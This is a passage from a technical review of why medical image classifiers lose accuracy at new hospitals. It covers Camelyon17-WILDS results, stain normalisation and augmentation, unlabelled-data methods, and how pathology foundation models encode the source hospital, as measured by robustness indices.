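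The chest X-ray study also offers some evidence that models can fail at a new hospital even when they cannot use the hospital as a shortcut. A model trained only at Mount Sinai cannot learn that Mount Sinai has more pneumonia than other hospitals. Its AUC still fell from 0.802 on new Mount Sinai images to 0.717 on NIH images, and the AUC of a model trained only at the NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai. Shortcuts within a hospital, such as the make of scanner, may have contributed, and differences in patients and labels may have too.

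Under annotation shift, a model can read an image perfectly and still predict the wrong label. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives the example of hospitals with different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, where no feature of the image could have the same relationship to the label at every hospital. The chest X-ray data may have a similar problem. Zech and colleagues took their Mount Sinai labels from written reports and counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. This is less of a concern in Camelyon17, where the same small group outlined the tumours for all five hospitals.

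### Equally accurate models that differ elsewhere

Many different models can usually do well on the training hospitals' images, and some of them work better than others at a new hospital. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with about the same error on new data from the training domains. Which of these models it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random starting weights.

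Extending the staining example shows this. Suppose the model also measures how crowded the nuclei are, and crowding equals darkness in every training patch. The model's score is *w* × darkness + (1 − *w*) × crowding, where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1. Every *w* gives the same scores on the training hospitals' patches, and so the same 93.3% accuracy. But at the hospital with darker staining, darkness rises while crowding stays the same. Accuracy there is 93.3% if *w* is 0, 88.1% if it is 0.5 and 74.9% if it is 1. More patches from the training hospitals would not help a developer choose between these models.

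D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the training data reward a shortcut. In the chest X-ray study, relying on which hospital an image came from improved the score on the training hospitals, so repeated training runs should all produce models with the same flaw. In an underspecified problem, a sound model scores as well as a flawed one, and repeated runs can produce either. The large differences between training runs on Camelyon17-WILDS are consistent with underspecification.

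D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions that differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training, and tested them on a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. This difference was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 images from the new camera. Two versions' predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease almost equally well on each familiar camera, but differed markedly in how well they matched it on the new one. A clinic that used the same threshold for both versions could get quite different results.

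A similar experiment with ten models for skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy on some skin types varied more between the models than overall accuracy did, but the variation was hard to explain by chance for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

### Is a better model at familiar hospitals also better elsewhere?

In many areas of image recognition, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on data from new sources. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and found that, on several datasets, in-distribution accuracy usually predicted out-of-distribution accuracy almost exactly. On satellite images from later years, for instance, a straight line relating the two accuracies explained 98% of the variation between models,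 after a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.

That transformation is Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the function used in the staining example. Miller and colleagues show why a straight line might appear with a simple theoretical model of two normally distributed classes. A shift multiplies the distance between the class means by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the means in a random direction that has nothing to do with how the classifier works. With many features, the random part hardly matters, and the result is approximately

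Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

The hospital with half the contrast fits this formula, with α = 0.5 and γ = 1. An old accuracy of 93.3% falls to Φ(0.75) = 77.3%, and a better model's 97.7% would fall to 84.1%, so the better model stays ahead. Darker staining instead shifts both classes in the same direction, along a feature that a tumour detector is likely to use. How much accuracy a model loses then depends on how heavily it relies on darkness, which its accuracy at the training hospitals may not show.

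Camelyon17-WILDS was one of the exceptions that Miller and colleagues reported. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar slides, accuracy at the unseen hospital ranged from about 50% to 95%. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Pretraining on everyday photographs did not strengthen the relationship between the two accuracies either, though strong random alterations to the training images made the results less variable. Miller and colleagues suggest that the results may vary partly because patches from the same slide are similar. When they filled another test set with altered copies of a few images, results on it also became more variable.

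Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that higher accuracy on familiar slides can come with lower accuracy at the unseen hospital. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained on Camelyon17-WILDS and retrained only the last layer, for between one and ten passes through the data. Repeating this with ten random starts for each network gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all the networks, longer training slightly raised accuracy on familiar slides and lowered it at the unseen hospital.

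The differences in accuracy on familiar slides were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracy. Those with higher accuracy on familiar slides also had higher accuracy at the unseen hospital, but only up to a point. Beyond it, higher accuracy on familiar slides went with lower accuracy at the unseen hospital, probably because the further gains came from features that work only at the training hospitals. Teney and colleagues prove that, in a simple linear model, adding such a feature can reduce the error on familiar data and increase it elsewhere.

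This decline was not visible when Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and included only classifiers trained for ten passes. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on familiar slides and very different accuracy at the unseen hospital, much as Miller and colleagues had found. Accuracy at the unseen hospital differed so much between networks that it hid the decline within each one.

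Both studies found that accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals is a poor guide to accuracy at a new hospital on Camelyon17. They disagree mainly about how reliably the two accuracies rise together on other datasets. Miller and colleagues compared models from very weak to very strong, which probably differ mostly in real skill at the task. Teney and colleagues looked at classifiers that were already good, and found that accuracy at the new hospital fell as accuracy on familiar slides rose. Both results would fit a curve that rises for most of its length and bends down near the end. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relationships, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

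The evidence for a decline on Camelyon17 is weaker than one might expect from the number of classifiers, because they all came from the same ten networks and the unseen hospital has only ten slides. Teney and colleagues retrained only the last layer, so fully retrained networks might behave differently. Koh and colleagues also found lower accuracy at the test hospital when they tuned their networks on familiar slides, but that difference could be chance.

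Label errors may also contribute. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make accuracy on new data fall as accuracy on familiar data rises. A model can raise its training score by using the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels, but this makes it less accurate when those features change. Camelyon17 has some label errors, but it is unknown whether they contribute to the drop in accuracy at its new hospital.

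Even if the decline is real, it does not mean every model must give up accuracy at familiar hospitals to do well at a new one. Teney and colleagues point out that the best methods on Camelyon17-WILDS at the time were more accurate than all of the paper's own classifiers at both familiar and new hospitals. Those methods used additional knowledge about the task, such as which differences between images a model should ignore.

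## Which methods raise accuracy on the unseen hospital?

Accuracy at the Camelyon17-WILDS test hospital has risen most when researchers varied or standardised the stain colours, used unlabelled slides from that hospital, or started from a pretrained network. Methods that penalise a network for treating hospitals differently did no better in 2021 than standard training, which reached 70.3%. Some scores are now above 96%, but researchers obtained them under different rules, so they can't all be ranked together.

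### Penalising differences between hospitals

Standard training ignores which hospital a patch came from. Koh and colleagues also tested three methods that use this information. In the formulas below, *R_d* is the average loss at training hospital *d*, where the loss measures how wrong the network's predictions are.

CORAL penalises a network whose features have different statistics at different hospitals. It minimises

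average loss + λ × Σ (‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖²).

The sum runs over pairs of hospitals *d* and *e*. μ_d is the mean of the features at hospital *d*, C_d is their covariance matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that allow the same linear classifier, *w*, to be the best one at every hospital. If *w* is the best everywhere, no small change to it can lower the loss at any hospital, so the slope of every *R_d* with respect to *w* is zero. The usual version of IRM therefore minimises

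average loss + λ × Σ ‖∇_w R_d‖².

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest *R_d* without a penalty term, so training concentrates on the hospital where the network currently performs worst.

At the test hospital, CORAL reached 59.5%, IRM 64.2% and Group DRO 68.4%. Only CORAL was clearly worse than standard training, by 10.8 points with a standard error of about 3.2 points over ten runs. IRM was 6.1 points lower, which is just under two standard errors, and Group DRO's 1.9-point gap could easily be chance.

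CORAL's result is surprising because, with a small enough penalty weight λ, the method is effectively standard training. Koh and colleagues chose λ using the validation hospital, so either all the values they tried were too large or accuracy on the validation hospital was a poor predictor of accuracy on the test hospital.

A penalty can also do harm by removing useful information. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* that the training hospitals differ in disease stage as well as colour. Most patients at two of them have stage pN1 disease, while nearly half at the third have the more advanced pN2, and the stage is related to how the tumour looks under the microscope.

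Suppose a network measures how crowded the nuclei are. Normal patches average 0.4 at both hospitals, but tumour patches average 0.6 at a hospital with early cancers and 0.8 at one with later cancers. Half of each hospital's patches are tumour, so the overall averages are 0.5 and 0.6. CORAL penalises this difference even though it comes from the disease. The network can reduce the penalty by measuring crowding less precisely, but it then becomes worse at finding tumour.

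Even a network that satisfies the penalty has only learned features that match across three hospitals, and a fourth hospital's staining may change those features. Group DRO probably fails because standard training can already fit all three hospitals very well, so there is no poorly fitted hospital to improve, and a colour cue that works at all three remains useful.

Of two more recent methods, Slavutsky and Blei's models the differences between hospitals explicitly instead of suppressing them. It had the highest accuracy at the held-out hospitals in their comparison, where every method used the same small network. In the other, *Causally Guided Gaussian Perturbations for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Medical Imaging*, Pei, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a second network to mark the parts of a patch that matter for the diagnosis, then add random noise to the rest. Combined with IRM,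 Group DRO or two similar methods, this gave 80.7% to 81.9% accuracy at the unseen hospital. The best earlier combination in their comparison reached 80.4%, and the gap between it and the new results is well within the variation between runs. They report a test set of 119,480 patches, but the official one has 85,054, so their scores may not be comparable with other papers'.

### Separating, standardising and varying the stains

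Methods designed for H&E slides start from how dye absorbs light. If a camera records brightness *I* in one colour channel, and *I*₀ where the glass is empty, the optical density is

OD = −log₁₀(*I* / *I*₀).

This scale is useful because optical density is proportional to the amount of dye. If empty glass has a red value of 255 and a stained pixel has 128, the pixel's optical density is 0.30. Twice as much dye would give a red value of 64 and an optical density of 0.60.

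Stain separation finds the amount of each dye at each pixel, *C*, from the equation OD = *WC*. The equation holds because the optical densities (OD) of two dyes in the same place add up. Each column of *W* describes how strongly one dye absorbs red, green and blue light.

As a simplified example with two colour channels, suppose one unit of haematoxylin adds 0.6 to the red density and 0.7 to the green, and one unit of eosin adds 0.1 to the red and 0.9 to the green. A pixel with a red density of 0.65 and a green density of 1.15 must contain one unit of haematoxylin and half a unit of eosin, because 0.6 + 0.05 = 0.65 and 0.7 + 0.45 = 1.15.

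*W* differs between laboratories, so a program has to estimate it from the image. The widely used Macenko method, from 2009, relies on every pixel being a mixture of two dyes, which means that the pixels lie close to a plane when plotted by their red, green and blue densities. The method finds this plane and takes the two most extreme directions within it as the colours of the pure dyes.

Stain normalisation then keeps the dye amounts and replaces *W* with that of a reference image. If the reference laboratory's haematoxylin adds 0.5 and 0.7 per unit, and its eosin 0.1 and 1.0, the example pixel's densities become 0.55 and 1.20. This gives the pixel roughly the colour it would have had in that laboratory.

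Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on Camelyon17-WILDS, with and without Macenko normalisation. Without it, the AUC was 0.998 on familiar hospitals and 0.754 at the test hospital. Normalising with a single training patch as the reference raised the test AUC to 0.984. The standard deviation over five runs fell from 0.059 to 0.001, which suggests that the networks trained without normalisation had differed mainly in how they used colour.

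An even simpler correction worked just as well. Aguilar and colleagues rescaled the colour channels of each patch separately, without modelling the dyes, and the AUC was 0.987. When they instead applied one fixed, random colour change to the images, the AUC fell to 0.631, so arbitrary colour changes do not explain the gain. Most of the loss in AUC at this hospital therefore seems to come from differences in colour and contrast that a program can remove one patch at a time.

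Colour augmentation instead makes the training images more varied. Gao and colleagues used a version called stain colour jitter, which separates the dyes in each training patch, changes the amount of each by a small random factor and offset, and recombines them. The network trains on the same tissue in many shades, so a particular shade no longer helps it predict the label. This gave 90.5% accuracy at the test hospital. The best of the alternatives they tried, which included generic image alterations, CORAL and IRM, gave 75.3%.

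Gao and colleagues call this a targeted augmentation because it randomises a misleading feature and leaves the useful ones unchanged. Mixing two patches, by contrast, lowered accuracy, perhaps because it blends the shapes of their cells.

They also analyse a simple linear model in which some features that vary between hospitals are useful and others are misleading. With few training hospitals, the data don't show which features are which, and adding patches from the same hospitals does not help. If training randomises only the misleading features, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *D*)/*D*, where *D* is the number of training hospitals. If it randomises every feature that varies between hospitals, part of the error remains however large *D* is. The result requires more than three training hospitals, so it doesn't strictly apply to Camelyon17-WILDS, which has three, but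 it helps explain why making a network ignore all differences between hospitals can reduce accuracy.

Augmentation has usually done better than normalisation in direct comparisons. According to Tomar, Binder and Kleppe in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024), Tellez and colleagues compared several versions of both in 2019 and found colour augmentation crucial for good results on outside test sets. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues also recommend augmentation, because normalisation adds a step every time the model is used and is sometimes unstable. For instance, it is hard to estimate the colour of a laboratory's eosin from a patch that contains almost none. Augmentation is used only during training, so a bad estimate affects a training image rather than a patient's result.

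### Learning from unlabelled slides

Labelling a slide takes a pathologist a long time, but every hospital has plenty of unlabelled ones. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added about three million unlabelled patches to Camelyon17-WILDS, taken from 90 slides per hospital that are not among the 50 labelled ones. The table shows accuracy at the test hospital when networks could also learn from its unlabelled patches, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. All methods except the first randomly altered the images, including their colour.

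| Method | Use of the unlabelled patches | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, no alterations | None | 70.8% (7.2) |
| Standard training | None | 82.0% (7.4) |
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of features between hospitals | 77.9% (6.6) |
| DANN | Penalises features that reveal the hospital to a second classifier | 68.4% (9.2) |
| Pseudo-Label | Trains on the network's own current predictions | 67.7% (8.2) |
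| FixMatch | Trains on its current predictions, using altered images | 71.0% (4.9) |
| Noisy Student | Trains a new network on the predictions of a finished one | 86.7% (1.7) |
| SwAV | Pretrains without any labels, then trains on the labelled patches | 91.4% (2.0) |

Four of the six methods did worse than standard training with the same image alterations, even though they also used unlabelled patches from the test hospital. One likely reason is that half of the labelled patches show tumour, while Sagawa and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the unlabelled ones do. CORAL and DANN train the network to produce similar features for both sets, which is possible only if it represents some of the new hospital's normal tissue like the training hospitals' tumours.

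Another problem with Pseudo-Label and FixMatch is that they use the network's predictions from the start of training, when many are wrong. Noisy Student trains one network to completion before using its predictions, and Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it does better because it updates the predicted labels more slowly. SwAV uses no predicted labels during pretraining. It learns to give similar features to differently altered versions of the same patch, so it learns from the new hospital's tissue before it is trained to detect tumours.

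These two methods also reduced the variation between runs, which matters to a hospital that will install only one network. But the network has to train on the new hospital's slides first, so both methods are adaptation to a known hospital rather than domain generalisation. A developer would have to repeat the training for each new hospital.

Test-time adaptation is a lighter alternative that adjusts a finished network as new images arrive. A common version recalculates the averages and variances the network uses to rescale its internal signals. In adaptive risk minimisation, a small extra network summarises a batch of unlabelled images and passes the summary to the classifier. When Zamanitajeddin and colleagues tested this method by leaving out each Camelyon17 hospital in turn, its accuracy averaged 94.7%, slightly below the 95.6% for standard training. Such methods can also wrongly treat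 a change in the tissue as a change in the stain, because a batch from a tumour-free slide will look different from one full of tumour, even in the same laboratory.

### Training a network to look at nuclei

Pathologists recognise cancer partly by the size, shape and arrangement of cell nuclei, which should vary less between laboratories than colour does. Tomar and colleagues therefore use a separate program to outline the nuclei in each training patch and produce a mask, which is a black-and-white image showing only the nuclei. They train the network on both images and minimise

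λ‖*z* − *z*′‖² + loss on the patch + loss on the mask,

where *z* and *z*′ are the network's features for the patch and for its mask. The first term rewards the network for describing the two images in the same way, which it can do only by concentrating on the nuclei. Half the time, the method also blanks out everything except the nuclei in the patch itself. It needs the masks only during training.

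Tomar and colleagues trained on a single hospital and tested on the other four, which is harder than the official test. They did this with each of the five hospitals in turn, with ten runs each, starting from a network pretrained on everyday photographs. The table gives the average accuracy with and without random changes to the colour and sharpness of the training images.

| Method | Without random changes | With random changes |
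|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.4% | 85.5% |
| Macenko normalisation | 73.3% | 82.4% |
| L2D, which learns to generate varied images | 77.8% | 89.1% |
| Nuclear masks | 89.2% | 91.8% |

Random colour changes alone raised accuracy by 23 points over standard training. Normalisation helped a network trained on only one hospital's colours, but combining it with random colour changes gave lower accuracy than standard training.

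The masks gave the best average in both columns, but their benefit varied a lot with the training hospital. With random colour changes, they raised accuracy from 74.8% to 90.4% for networks trained at centre 3 and from 78.9% to 92.2% for those trained at centre 1. For networks trained at centre 0, accuracy fell slightly, from 93.1% to 91.8%. The method seems most useful where ordinary colour augmentation leaves a large accuracy gap.

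Tomar and colleagues then tested the networks on a collection of breast tumours that they had not used while developing the method. Every method's accuracy was 12 to 14 points lower than on Camelyon17, but their relative performance was similar. Part of the drop may be because healthy breast tissue contains epithelial cells, the type from which most breast cancers arise, while epithelial cells in a lymph node are almost always tumour.

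### Starting from a pretrained network

A network with random starting weights has to learn what tissue looks like from 30 slides. A pretrained network starts with image features that can help even if it learned them from other kinds of images.

Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a large network trained on images and captions from the internet, and adjusted all its weights on the Camelyon17-WILDS training patches. Accuracy at the test hospital was 96.0% without any stain technique and 97.1% with stain colour jitter. Both versions scored about 99.5% on familiar hospitals, so the gap shrank from more than 20 points to two or three.

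Training a linear probe takes much less computation, because it leaves the pretrained network unchanged. *HypCBC* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers on features from DINOv2, which had learned from ordinary images without labels. With standard training, the AUC at the test hospital was 98.3%. This does not show that the probe was more accurate than the adjusted CLIP network, because accuracy can fall by 18 points while the AUC stays at 98.3%, as the staining example showed. Scores of "97 to 98%" for pretrained models therefore need checking to see whether they are AUC or accuracy.

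Di Salvo and colleagues also trained classifiers on the same features with IRM, CORAL, Group DRO and several other methods, including one of their own that arranges the features in a curved space. All AUCs were between 0.981 and 0.984. With good features fixed in advance, the training method hardly mattered on this dataset, and CORAL no longer did any harm.

A model can rank images well and still give inaccurate probabilities. In *PRISM*, Koyun (2026) trained linear probes on eight pretrained models, using one Camelyon17 hospital at a time, and tested them at each of the other four. More labelled patches from the training hospital generally made the probabilities at the other hospitals more accurate. On other pairs of datasets, where the probes ranked new images poorly, more labels often made the probabilities worse. A correction fitted at the original hospital could also make them worse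 on those pairs. Developers therefore can't assume that a probe's probabilities will stay accurate at a new site, even if they carefully corrected them at the original one.

### Thirty methods under the same conditions

Papers differ in their networks, settings and image alterations, and these differences can easily be larger than the effect of a method. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues reduced this problem by testing 30 methods with the same network, a ResNet-50, on Camelyon17 and two other pathology tasks, identifying dividing cells and finding tumour in four types of cancer. They left each domain out of training in turn and trained every method nine times per left-out domain. They then repeated everything with much smaller training sets, for a total of 7,560 runs.

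Self-supervised pretraining had the highest average F1 score over the three tasks (87.7%), followed by stain augmentation (86.5%). F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct. The self-supervised network had first learned from 19 million unlabelled pathology patches instead of everyday photographs. Standard training scored 82.6% and ranked 17th.

The differences on Camelyon17 alone were smaller. The table shows the average accuracy over the five left-out hospitals for some of the methods.

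| Method | All patches | 1% of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stain augmentation | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| CORAL | 96.0% | 85.3% |
| Standard training | 95.6% | 88.2% |
| Self-supervised pretraining | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| IRM | 94.9% | 88.1% |
| Group DRO | 94.6% | 88.1% |
| Macenko normalisation | 93.3% | 92.0% |

With all the patches, stain augmentation beat standard training by 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The advantage of pathology pretraining appears when labelled patches are scarce. With 1% of the data, it lost only half a point of accuracy, while standard training lost more than seven. But that 1% is a random sample of patches and may still include most of the slides, so the result could differ at a hospital with only a few labelled slides.

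Standard training reached 95.6% accuracy in the newer study and 70.3% in 2021, although both used patches from the same 50 slides. The newer study used pretrained networks, trained them on data from four hospitals instead of three, and made simple alterations to the training images. Its average accuracy also includes results from easier hospitals. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues reported the highest accuracy at Canisius-Wilhelmina and Radboud, probably because the two hospitals shared a scanner.

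In the official split, the test hospital's scanner may have been new to the networks. Tomar and colleagues state that the three training hospitals used one scanner and that the validation and test hospitals each used a different one. However, this would make Rijnstate a training hospital, which conflicts with the order of the competition's tables.

### What a high score means

Networks trained from scratch still lose accuracy at new hospitals. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the 2021 baseline and found 96.6% accuracy on familiar hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two outside ones. Researchers have reached 97% on Camelyon17-WILDS, but accuracy depends heavily on the starting network and the treatment of colour.

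The high-scoring methods also drew on different extra data or knowledge. SwAV reached 91.4% using 90 unlabelled slides from the test hospital, and CLIP reached 97.1% using a very large collection of outside images. Stain colour jitter reached 90.5% with neither, though it used knowledge of how H&E slides vary. Sagawa and colleagues ask researchers to state which unlabelled data they used. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a method would work at a hospital that has supplied no slides.

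Even when a method uses no outside images, researchers usually tune it on labelled patches from the validation hospital, which many developers would not have. Colour methods don't seem to depend on this tuning. Aguilar and colleagues used only hospitals seen in training to decide when to stop training, and still reached an AUC of 0.984 with colour normalisation.

Researchers have also been reporting results on the same ten test slides since 2021, which makes the best published score too high. Suppose 20 methods are equally good and chance moves each reported average by about 2 points. The highest of the 20 will be nearly 4 points above the true value, on average. More runs would help only partly, because every run uses the same patients.

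Reusing the same test hospital can also influence the design of methods, because anyone who has seen its unusual colours has a good reason to try colour augmentation. The benefit of colour augmentation is still unlikely to be specific to that hospital, since Tomar and colleagues found a large average gain when they trained on each of the five hospitals in turn. Differences of a point or two between the leading methods are much less reliable.

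Pretraining is also a concern because the Camelyon slides are public, and a large collection of pathology images could include them. A network pretrained on the test hospital's slides would benefit in the same way as SwAV, even without labels. SwAV did 9.4 points better than standard training with the same image alterations, which roughly indicates how much such exposure could help. The risk is probably small for networks pretrained on general internet images and larger for pathology models.

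Zamanitajeddin and colleagues found this kind of overlap in their own benchmark. Their self-supervised network had learned from slides in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive that also supplied the images for their task with four types of cancer. They consider its lead on that task unfair to the other methods. Camelyon17 is separate from the archive, so the overlap does not affect the network's 95.4% accuracy there, but with the full training set that accuracy was no better than standard training achieved.

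## Do pathology foundation models still recognise the hospital?

Pathology foundation models still recognise the hospital a slide came from. A simple classifier can usually identify it from their features with around 90% accuracy or better. This does little damage if the diagnostic classifier is trained on balanced data, but it can do a lot if most of the cancer slides in the training data came from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another.

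*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* points out that foundation models learn from slides made by many laboratories and scanners, which could make them less sensitive to such differences than networks pretrained on everyday photographs. But their pretraining uses no diagnoses. It trains a network to represent whatever recurs in the images, including a laboratory's particular shade of purple as well as the shapes of tumour cells.

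### PathoROB

The broadest test so far is PathoROB, a public benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute whose members helped to build it, PathoROB contains about 100,000 patches in four datasets, covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. The researchers ran 20 foundation models and trained linear probes to predict each patch's hospital from the models' features. The probes were correct for 88% to 98% of held-out patches, depending on the model.

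They also drew maps that place patches with similar features close together. In the map for Phikon-v2, Camelyon patches separate mainly by hospital. In the map for another model, Virchow2, they separate mainly into tumour and normal tissue, and by hospital only within those groups.

PathoROB's main score, the robustness index, measures this difference on a scale from 0 (hospital dominates) to 1 (biology dominates). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark that cites an earlier version of the study, reports that the 20 models scored from 0.463 to 0.877. Models pretrained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69), as did models trained on images paired with text.

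Some of PathoROB's creators work for Aignostics, a Berlin company that develops a competing foundation model, so independent results are useful. Other groups have since run the benchmark.

### How the robustness index works

The calculation in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) starts with one patch, for example a tumour patch from Radboud. It ranks the other patches by how similar their features are to those of this patch, leaving out patches from the same slide, which would be similar anyway. The *k* most similar patches are the patch's neighbours, and each belongs to one of four groups.

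| | Same hospital | Other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Same class** | SS: ignored | SO: evidence for biology |
| **Other class** | OS: evidence for the hospital | OO: ignored |

An SS neighbour doesn't help separate the effects of tissue and stain, because it might be close for either reason. An OO neighbour shares neither with the reference patch. If the reference is a tumour patch from Radboud, a tumour patch from Utrecht is an SO neighbour, and it can be close only because the features respond to the tissue more than to the hospital. A normal patch from Radboud is an OS neighbour, and its closeness suggests that the features respond more to the hospital.

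The last step is to repeat the count for every patch, add up the totals and calculate

robustness index = SO / (SO + OS).

If the totals are 30 SO and 10 OS neighbours, the index is 30/40 = 0.75. Equal totals give 0.5.

An older measure has the same name. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, divided the number of neighbours of the same class by the number from the same hospital:

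older ratio = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS).

This ratio has no upper limit and equals 1 exactly when SO and OS are equal, so on the same neighbours the two measures give the same answer about which influence is stronger. They can differ a lot on how much stronger it is, because the older ratio includes SS neighbours in both its numerator and its denominator. With 30 SO, 10 OS and 55 SS neighbours, the older ratio is 85/65, or 1.31. With 955 SS neighbours instead, it would be 985/965, or 1.02, while the newer index would be 0.75 in both cases.

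De Jong and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 patches of five cancer types from The Cancer Genome Atlas, using 50 neighbours per patch. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h, the successor to UNI, had 0.93 and Phikon-v2 had 0.74. In this 2025 test, 0.93 means that the hospital slightly outweighed the cancer type, but on PathoROB's scale it would be an excellent result.

### Tumour and hospital in the same features

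Grisi and colleagues ran 20 pathology models on PathoROB's Camelyon subset, which has 5,100 tumour patches and 5,100 normal ones from each of two hospitals, Radboud and Utrecht. Utrecht is probably also the test hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS, and its patches are noticeably more purple. To see whether the models' features reveal tumour status and hospital, Grisi and colleagues predicted each one by a majority vote of a patch's 11 nearest neighbours. The table shows some of the results. Its last column gives the share of patches with at least one SO or OS neighbour, since only those patches affect the index.

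| Model | Tumour accuracy | Hospital accuracy | Robustness index | Patches that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 38% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31% |
| CONCH | 97.1% | 95.4% | 0.662 | 36% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13% |
| UNI | 98.2% | 99.9% | 0.108 | 10% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 17% |
| Hibou-L | 97.1% | 100.0% | 0.013 | 12% |
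| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 68% |

Every model's features make it easy to predict both whether a patch contains tumour and which hospital it came from. CONCH and Hibou-L recognise tumour equally well, but CONCH's index is 0.662 and Hibou-L's is 0.013. In Hibou-L's features, a tumour patch is almost always closer to normal tissue from its own hospital than to a tumour patch from the other hospital.

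A high index doesn't guarantee a good model, either. DINOv2-B has a higher index than 12 of the 20 pathology models but is worse than all of them at recognising tumour.

The index also has technical weaknesses. PathoROB sets *k* to the number of neighbours that best predicts the biological class. On Camelyon this favours small neighbourhoods, and 86% to 93% of the neighbours are SS patches, which the index ignores. The nearest SO or OS patch is typically around the 149th neighbour, but the index uses only the first 11. UNI2-h's score therefore depends on 13% of the patches and CONCH's on a different 36%.

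Scores on different datasets are not quite comparable. PathoROB's oesophageal dataset has equal numbers of patches for six tissue classes at three hospitals, so each patch has two SO groups and five OS groups. Features that carried no information would score about 2/7 (0.29) on this dataset, compared with 0.5 on Camelyon.

Grisi and colleagues propose a measure that uses every patch. For each one, they find the five nearest SO patches and the five nearest OS patches, take the average distances *d*_SO and *d*_OS, and calculate

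margin = (*d*_OS − *d*_SO) / (*d*_OS + *d*_SO).

If the OS patches are 0.3 away on average and the SO patches 0.2, the margin is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A negative margin means the hospital dominates. The margin ranks the models in nearly the same order as the index, with a rank correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon, but it also shows how results vary between patches. It was zero or negative for 9% of patches with GenBio-PathFM, 13% with Virchow2 and 99% with Hibou-L. For every model, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin, so a good overall score can hide a group of images for which the hospital still dominates.

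*Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) presents a simpler alternative that measures only how tightly the images from each hospital cluster together. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues found in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) that models with less of this clustering consistently had higher robustness indices.

### Why scores on Camelyon17-WILDS can still be high

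Probes on pretrained features reach an AUC of about 98% at the unseen hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS, even though the same features clearly reveal the hospital. This is possible because a classifier can ignore information that doesn't help it predict the label.

Suppose a foundation model describes each patch with two numbers. The first is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and the second is 3 for hospital A and 0 for hospital B. Each patch is at a distance of 1 from patches of the other class at its own hospital, and 3 from patches of its own class at the other hospital. With a small neighbourhood, the index would be close to 0.

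If the training data contain both classes from both hospitals, only the first number predicts the label. A linear classifier can set a threshold of 0.5 on it, ignore the second number and get every patch right. It would also work at a third hospital where the second number was 5.

Now suppose that all the tumour patches in the training data come from hospital A and all the normal ones from hospital B. Both numbers predict the label perfectly, but the second separates the classes by three times as much. The linear classifier with the widest gap between the two classes calculates

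score = first number + 3 × second number

and calls a patch tumour if the score is above 5. The table shows its predictions on all four kinds of patch.

| Patch | First number | Second number | Score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 1 | 3 | 10 | Tumour |
| Tumour, hospital B | 1 | 0 | 1 | Normal (wrong) |
| Normal, hospital A | 0 | 3 | 9 | Tumour (wrong) |
| Normal, hospital B | 0 | 0 | 0 | Normal |

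Both cases use the same features and differ only in the choice of training patches. Camelyon17-WILDS resembles the balanced case because each hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. A high score on it shows that a probe can detect tumour from the features when the hospital doesn't predict the label, but not what the probe would do if trained on less balanced data.

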